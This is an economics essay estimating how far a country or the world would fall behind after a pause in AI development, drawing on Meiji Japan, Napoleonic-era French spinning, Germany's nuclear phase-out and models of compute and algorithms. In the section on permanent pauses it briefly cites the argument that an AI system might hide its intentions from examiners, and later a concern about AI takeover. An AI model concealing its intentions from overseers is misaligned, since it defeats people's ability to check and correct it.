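For most of its isolation, Japan imposed the death penalty for importing books in European languages other than Dutch. According to *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874* (Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues, 2019), Japan's economy still grew, but more slowly than those of north-western Europe, so it kept falling behind. American warships forced the country to admit foreigners in 1854, and it opened to trade with the West in 1858.

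Japan did not industrialise quickly after gaining access to foreign goods. In 1883, after 25 years of free trade, 80 per cent of its exports were still unprocessed goods. The share of manufactured goods then tripled in 13 years, to about 60 per cent. Japan had no modern spinning or weaving mills in 1870, but by 1910 its mills produced almost as much per unit of capital as Britain's.

In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue that Japan began to industrialise rapidly when its entrepreneurs could read about modern industry in their own language. In 1870, 84 per cent of the technical books they counted in 33 languages were in English, French, German or Italian. Japanese had no words for the steam engine or the telegraph. The man who set up Japan's first cotton-spinning mill relied on an English book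 that he couldn't read, and had to wait a year for a Dutch translation.

The Japanese government paid for dictionaries that gave translators a shared technical vocabulary. It also employed at least 74 per cent of the people known to have translated technical books between 1870 and 1885. Private publishers had little reason to pay for this work, since a competitor could paraphrase a translation and sell it. By 1890 only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

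To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues compared the wording of each industry's technical manuals with that of British patents. Industries with more similar wording could probably use more British technology. For each standard deviation of extra similarity (roughly the typical gap between an industry and the average), a Japanese industry's exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity 1.2 points faster. This pattern appeared only after the books became available, and on average it was absent in countries without such books in their own languages.

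The timing supports this explanation, but other things were changing too. Between 1874 and 1890, the share of boys attending elementary school rose from 40 to 91 per cent. The government also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, and a new land tax helped pay for this. Juhász and colleagues say only that technical books may have been necessary for industrialisation, not that they were enough.

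P would probably recover much sooner than Japan did, because it would already have schools and engineers, and AI could translate a manual in minutes. But Japan's experience suggests that a government may have to pay for learning after it lifts a restriction, particularly where companies can't keep the benefits to themselves. For example, P's government might pay for public guides to F's methods or hire people who had used them.

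### Lasting effects of a temporary shock

French cotton spinning shows how a short interruption can change where an industry is located for most of a century. Around 1790, Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, an early type of spinning machine, and France had 900. Britain banned the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. The French could get drawings of the machines and some help from English and Irish engineers, but they had difficulty gaining the experience that British spinners had.

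During the Napoleonic Wars of 1803 to 1815, France tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe. Some goods still got through, but British yarn reached northern France by longer and more expensive routes, while the routes to the south changed little. Spinners in the north therefore had much more protection from British competition than those in the south.

In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2015) used this difference to study the effects of protection. The better-protected regions built more spinning capacity. For each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of the blockade, it had about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. The original machines lasted only about ten years, so they would have worn out long before then. Firms in regions with more spinning were also more productive 30 years later, probably in part because they had learned from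 experience and from one another. Meanwhile, spinning capacity shrank in regions farther south.

A development pause would put P's AI companies in a position more like that of the southern spinners. F's companies would gain experience while P's stood still, and the industry might stay in F long after P lifted its restrictions. But the effect on income may not last as long. Juhász (2018) found that the better-protected regions had higher industrial output per person up to the second half of the nineteenth century, "but not later". The study compares regions within France, so it doesn't show how much France as a whole gained.

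Juhász has warned against applying the result directly to modern economies, because multinationals can now move technology and people much more easily, so countries may reach the frontier faster (American Economic Association, 2017). This should help a country that pauses, unless the frontier country restricts such movement as Britain did.

### Pauses that never end

Catch-up growth can make up for a pause only if the pause ends. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a temporary pause could easily become permanent. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

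Barnett's main reason is that nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, since it might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. A government that demanded proof before lifting a pause might have to keep extending it. Computing power would also grow during the pause, so AI could improve very suddenly once it ended, and governments might be afraid to end it. People who opposed AI for other reasons, such as losing their jobs, would also want to keep the restrictions.

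Barnett's example is Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. A complete phase-out followed, and the last three reactors closed in 2023. But the German government had already agreed on a phase-out with the reactors' operators in June 2001, as Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026) recounts. A later government postponed the closures in 2010, months before Fukushima. The moratorium therefore returned Germany to a policy that already had strong support, which makes it weaker evidence that a pause can become permanent by accident.

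Germans are now debating whether to reverse the decision. The far-right party AfD proposed a restart in March 2026, according to CNA's *歐洲能源變局* (2026), but many people who grew up in the anti-nuclear movement firmly oppose one. In June, a group of former plant managers and other experts told the government that reactivating nuclear power was "technically feasible and sensible" (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026)). Even if they are right, some reactors have already been shut for 15 years, since a moratorium that was meant to last three months.

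Other moratoria did end. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed them after agreeing on safety rules at a conference in 1975. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and lifted the halt in 2017 after introducing a new review process. By contrast, many countries' bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit show no sign of ending.

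Barnett also counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests as one that became permanent, but it collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States soon followed. The treaty that banned tests above ground came two years later.

These cases are too few and too different to give a reliable estimate of how often pauses become permanent. Pauses seem more likely to end when somebody can meet the conditions for resuming. OpenAI could change how it handled Italians' data, and biologists could agree on laboratory rules, but nobody can satisfy a moral objection to cloning by making it safer. A requirement to prove that AI is safe could be equally hard to meet. An end date helps less than one might expect, since Germany's moratorium had one and still led to a permanent phase-out.

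A country that paused alone would come under growing pressure to resume as others pulled ahead. That pressure worked slowly in Brazil, where the restrictions lasted about 15 years even though they had little popular support by the end. A similar delay with AI would leave a country much further behind in income. If P planned a two-year pause but it lasted ten, and AI added 16 points a year to F's growth throughout, P would resume with 20 per cent of F's income instead of 73 per cent.

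### How fast the frontier was moving

Japan's slow start did less damage than it might have because Britain was growing slowly. *How did Japan catch‐up with the West?* (Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu, 2026) dates the start of Japan's catch-up with Britain to after 1890, at least 32 years after Japan opened to trade. British income per person grew by about 1 per cent a year in that period, or some 38 per cent in total. F gets that far ahead of P in two years. If P took nearly as long as Japan to start learning, it would have a much larger gap to close by copying.

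Japan started gaining on the United States later than on Britain, which was growing more slowly. Broadberry and his co-authors now think the gains on the United States began only after the First World War. An earlier paper, *How Did Japan Catch Up on the West?* by Broadberry, Fukao and Zammit, dated them to after 1950 and attributed the delay to unusually rapid American growth before then. Japan, with the same schools and institutions, could therefore be catching up with one leader but not another. This fits Nelson and Phelps's model, in which followers are further behind when the frontier advances faster.

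Germany's experience with nuclear power is weak evidence about catching up in AI. Reactors improve slowly, and one restarted after several years would produce as much electricity as before, whereas an AI model switched off for that long would be badly out of date. Restarting nuclear power also depends on particular buildings and trained crews, while P could download a newer model.

Italy is the only one of these countries that restricted AI itself, and like P, it was already rich and well educated. But its four-week block on ChatGPT in 2023 is a poor test of recovery from a long pause. Even if AI had been adding 16 percentage points a year to growth elsewhere, a four-week delay would have left Italy only about 1 per cent behind, and ChatGPT was adding nowhere near that much at the time.

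Brazil's computer makers faced the fastest-moving frontier, and after years of copying they were still three to five years behind. Computers were only a small part of the economy in the 1980s, so this lag cost Brazil much less than a similar lag in AI might cost P. If P's use of AI trailed F's by four years, P would have 90 per cent of F's income with a boost of 2.5 points, and 53 per cent with a boost of 16. However, Brazil's lag persisted partly because the government kept better foreign machines out, whereas P could buy F's AI as soon as its pause ended, if F was willing to sell.

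## If every country pauses together

If F and P both pause for two years, neither falls behind the other, but neither has anyone to copy from afterwards, so a high copying rate doesn't help them recover. To recover, the world has to return to the income path it would have followed without the pause. If AI later raises growth to 18 per cent permanently, world income stays at 73 per cent of that path unless AI improves faster after the pause than it otherwise would have.

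The loss would also be hard to measure, because no country would have kept developing frontier models to provide a comparison. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asks how much growth the world would give up for each year without new frontier models, and reports not having seen a great analysis of the question.

### Moving the whole curve

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) pictures people's quality of life over time as a mostly rising curve. If all kinds of progress came a year earlier, the whole curve would shift a year to the left. In his chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a delay shifts the curve to the right, and a flat stretch at today's level fills the gap.

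The world's loss depends on how the curve continues. Suppose world income is 100 now, nothing improves during a two-year pause, and income would eventually reach 605, F's income in year 10 of the earlier example. Ord measures value rather than income, and extra income matters less to rich people, but using income keeps the arithmetic simple.

- If growth continues for ever, the world is always two years behind. The yearly loss keeps growing, and the total has no limit.
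- If income levels off at 605, the world gets there two years late and then loses nothing more. The total loss is 2 × (605 − 100), or 1,010, about ten years of present income. It is the same whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a million.
- If humanity's end also comes two years later because of the delay, the world loses nothing. It has every year it would have had, plus two more at 100.

An asteroid would arrive on the same date whatever people did. But faster progress would bring humanity's end forward if, for example, some future invention were certain to destroy humanity soon after its discovery. Ord compares advancing progress in that case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

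Ord thinks economists have missed this because their models usually assume that progress never ends. In such models, each generation can enjoy benefits that would otherwise have gone to the next, without any generation ever losing out. Ord compares this to a Ponzi scheme.

Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely. But if humanity's final years are ten times as good as the present ones, advancing progress is worthwhile on average as long as the end date has at least a 10 per cent chance of being fixed. Delaying all progress would therefore be worthwhile only if there were more than a 90 per cent chance that the end date would be delayed too. That condition is hard to meet, but the calculation leaves out any effect a pause might have on the danger itself.

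The calculation also assumes that every kind of progress moves together. If only some fields moved ahead, Ord expects the others would hold them back. But if chips, robots and power grids can advance without better AI, they could keep improving during an AI pause and help AI make up some of the lost time afterwards.

### AI as the source of growth

Matthew Barnett, who also warned that a pause might become permanent, thinks pausing AI would eventually mean pausing nearly everything. Supporters of a pause often say they favour technology and growth, with AI as the single exception. Barnett finds this convincing only while AI is one technology among many. Once AI can replace human labour, growth might be ten times as fast, and AI would account for most inventions and improvements in living standards. He compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have threatened progress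 in most other technologies.

Whether Barnett is right depends on B, the growth boost. AI would account for nearly nine tenths of all growth if it added 16 percentage points to growth of 2 per cent, but a fifth if it added half a point. Even with the larger boost, a development pause would leave existing models in use, and many firms are years behind what those models can do. Guthmann lists other work that could continue, such as adapting models to particular jobs, improving the software around them and running data centres more efficiently.

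One reader told Barnett that growth would rise above 5 per cent a year even if AI stopped improving in 2027, because companies would keep putting existing AI into robots. The reader expected robots to take over at least a tenth of manual work by 2030 despite a pause. Barnett doubted that robots would do that much by 2030 even without a pause, and pointed out that the best-known pause proposals would limit the supply of chips. Robots learn partly in computer simulations, so fewer chips would slow robotics too, though less than chatbots.

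### Two missing years of algorithms

AI improves when developers use more compute, better algorithms or better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. If chip factories kept working during a pause, compute would accumulate while work on algorithms stopped. Such a stock of unused inputs or abilities is called an overhang.

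The best available estimate of what would be missing comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, and related ability to training compute:

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had built with the same methods. They found that the compute needed to reach a given ability had fallen about sixfold a year. If algorithms did not improve for two years, a developer would need 36 times as much compute at the restart as it would have without the pause.

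On the same scale, the best models gained 0.55 units of ability a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms accounted for about 0.3 units of that yearly gain. After a two-year pause in algorithmic work, new models would therefore be about 0.6 units less capable than they would have been without the pause, even if developers trained them with just as much compute.

The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, so the missing gain over two years could be between nothing and 2,500-fold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year, which would make the missing gain ninefold.

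Recent statements from Anthropic suggest that algorithms matter a great deal. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits them with most of the recent growth in ability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

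The no-pause path may already be steeper than the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict text before their final training. Since early 2026, the models' errors have been falling about seven times as fast as they did from 2022 to 2025. At that pace, a two-year pause would forgo as much progress on this measure as 14 years would have produced at the old one. But the measure reflects compute as well as algorithms, and it leaves out the later training that teaches models to solve problems.

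A real pause probably wouldn't stop all work on algorithms. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that agreements based on monitoring large data centres won't work if frontier models need little compute. According to one reply, however, Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If researchers evaded the limits, there would be less progress to catch up on when the pause ended, much as smuggled computers shortened Brazil's lag.

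### What extra compute could restore

The chips that piled up during a pause wouldn't make up for the missing algorithms, because the world would have had those chips anyway. To catch up, developers would need to train on more compute than they would have used without the pause. By the formula of Ho and colleagues, twice as much compute would restore 19 per cent of the missing ability, ten times as much would restore 64 per cent, and 36 times as much would restore all of it.

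Developers could get some extra compute by taking it from other uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most compute have less than half of the world's total, or under a tenth each on average. A single project with every AI chip in the world would therefore have more than ten times as much compute as the average leading developer. Even that might restore only about two thirds of the missing ability, and it would leave no chips to run AI for anyone else.

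The formula may understate the effect of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many algorithms that help little in small training runs help much more in large ones. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, its advantage over older designs grows with scale. Larger training runs after a pause might therefore get more out of algorithms that researchers already had. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this.

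Researchers can also develop ideas before they have the chips to use them. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* points out that many of the founding ideas of AI date from the 1950s and 1960s, when computers were too weak to use them. Researchers might produce more such ideas during a pause, but if they couldn't run large experiments, they would have trouble finding methods that work only at scale.

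Compute can also help by speeding up research after the restart. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress on algorithms is proportional to research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this model, if labour stays the same, doubling compute makes research about 1.4 times as fast.

The table applies this model to a two-year pause during which chips accumulate as fast as they would have without one. The last column shows how long algorithms would take after the restart to reach the level they would have had if nobody had paused.

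| Growth in research compute each year | Research speed at the restart (before the pause = 1) | Time needed to do the missed research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 24 months |
| Twofold | 1.9 | 15 months |
| Fourfold | 3.5 | 10 months |

Without the pause, research would also have sped up as chips accumulated, so the pause leaves more than two years' worth of work at the old pace undone. But researchers can do that work faster after the restart than they could have during the pause, because they have all the accumulated chips from the first day. With fourfold growth, algorithms are only ten months behind the no-pause path by the time researchers have caught up on the missed work. If this happened before AI was adding much to growth, and AI later added 16 points a year, world income would settle at no less than 87 per cent of the no-pause path, instead of 73 per cent.

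Fourfold growth is plausible. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's is tripling each year. But companies might not keep increasing spending this quickly if they couldn't train better models. The table also assumes that researchers get the same help from AI with or without a pause. Without a pause, two more years of development would have given them better AI to work with, so the true delay would be longer than the table shows.

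### Where the money would go

In May 2026, the investor Peter McCluskey modelled a worldwide pause. In his scenario, an international agency strictly limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028, and progress becomes five times slower. If algorithms would otherwise have improved sixfold a year, they would end the pause about 18-fold behind where they would have been, compared with 36-fold if progress had stopped completely.

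McCluskey assumes that spending on training falls by 90 per cent. This makes compute cheaper, so people use existing models more. Robotics continues much as before, because it no longer competes with AI training for money and chips. McCluskey thinks today's AI is nearly intelligent enough for robots to transform the economy, and that most of the remaining work is ordinary engineering.

The American stock market falls by 28 per cent when the pause begins and is still down 18 per cent a year later. The leading AI developers lose more than two thirds of their value and recover little of it. Companies outside AI lose 12 per cent of their value but return almost to their earlier level within a year.

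In this model the world never catches up to where it would have been without a pause. AI revenue in 2030, just after the pause, is 43 per cent of what it would have been, and by 2040 it is 13 per cent. The gap widens because McCluskey assumes that regulation keeps progress at half its unrestricted rate after the pause. The length of the pause hardly affects the fall in share prices, which is 27.5 per cent for a one-year pause and 29.6 per cent for a four-year pause. The regulation that follows a pause could therefore cost far more than the pause.

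The dollar figures deserve little weight because they rest on McCluskey's assumption that growth would otherwise have climbed to 30 per cent a year by 2040. The 30 per cent figure is a guess at what investors would believe in 2028, not a forecast of growth.

If McCluskey is right about robotics, work in other fields could make up for some of the delay without any improvement in algorithms. Suppose factories need both better AI and a large supply of robots before they can automate fully. Without a pause, the AI is ready in year 5 and the robots in year 8. A two-year pause delays the AI until year 7, but the factories still automate in year 8. If the robots would also have been ready in year 5, the pause delays automation by the full two years.

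### A sudden restart

The faster the world recovers, the more abruptly AI improves after the pause. With fourfold growth in compute, researchers would do in ten months what would have taken about four years at the pre-pause pace. If governments had paused to give schools, workers or safety testers more time to keep up with AI, such a sudden improvement could undo much of what the pause had achieved. These groups would still have had two years to prepare, and firms' slow adoption would soften the effect on jobs, but safety testers would have to deal with the new models straight away.

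A milder pause could end abruptly too. In Larsen and Dean's example, a developer moves most of its research compute to other work, mainly serving customers. It could quickly switch those chips back and have 3.4 times as much research compute as during the pause, which by Tadepalli's formula would make research about 1.7 times as fast. Larsen and Dean think the year their plan gains is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use that time to agree on more lasting rules.

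Governments could avoid a sudden jump by raising the limit on research compute in steps. But researchers would then take longer to make up the missed work, and more of the original two-year delay would remain.
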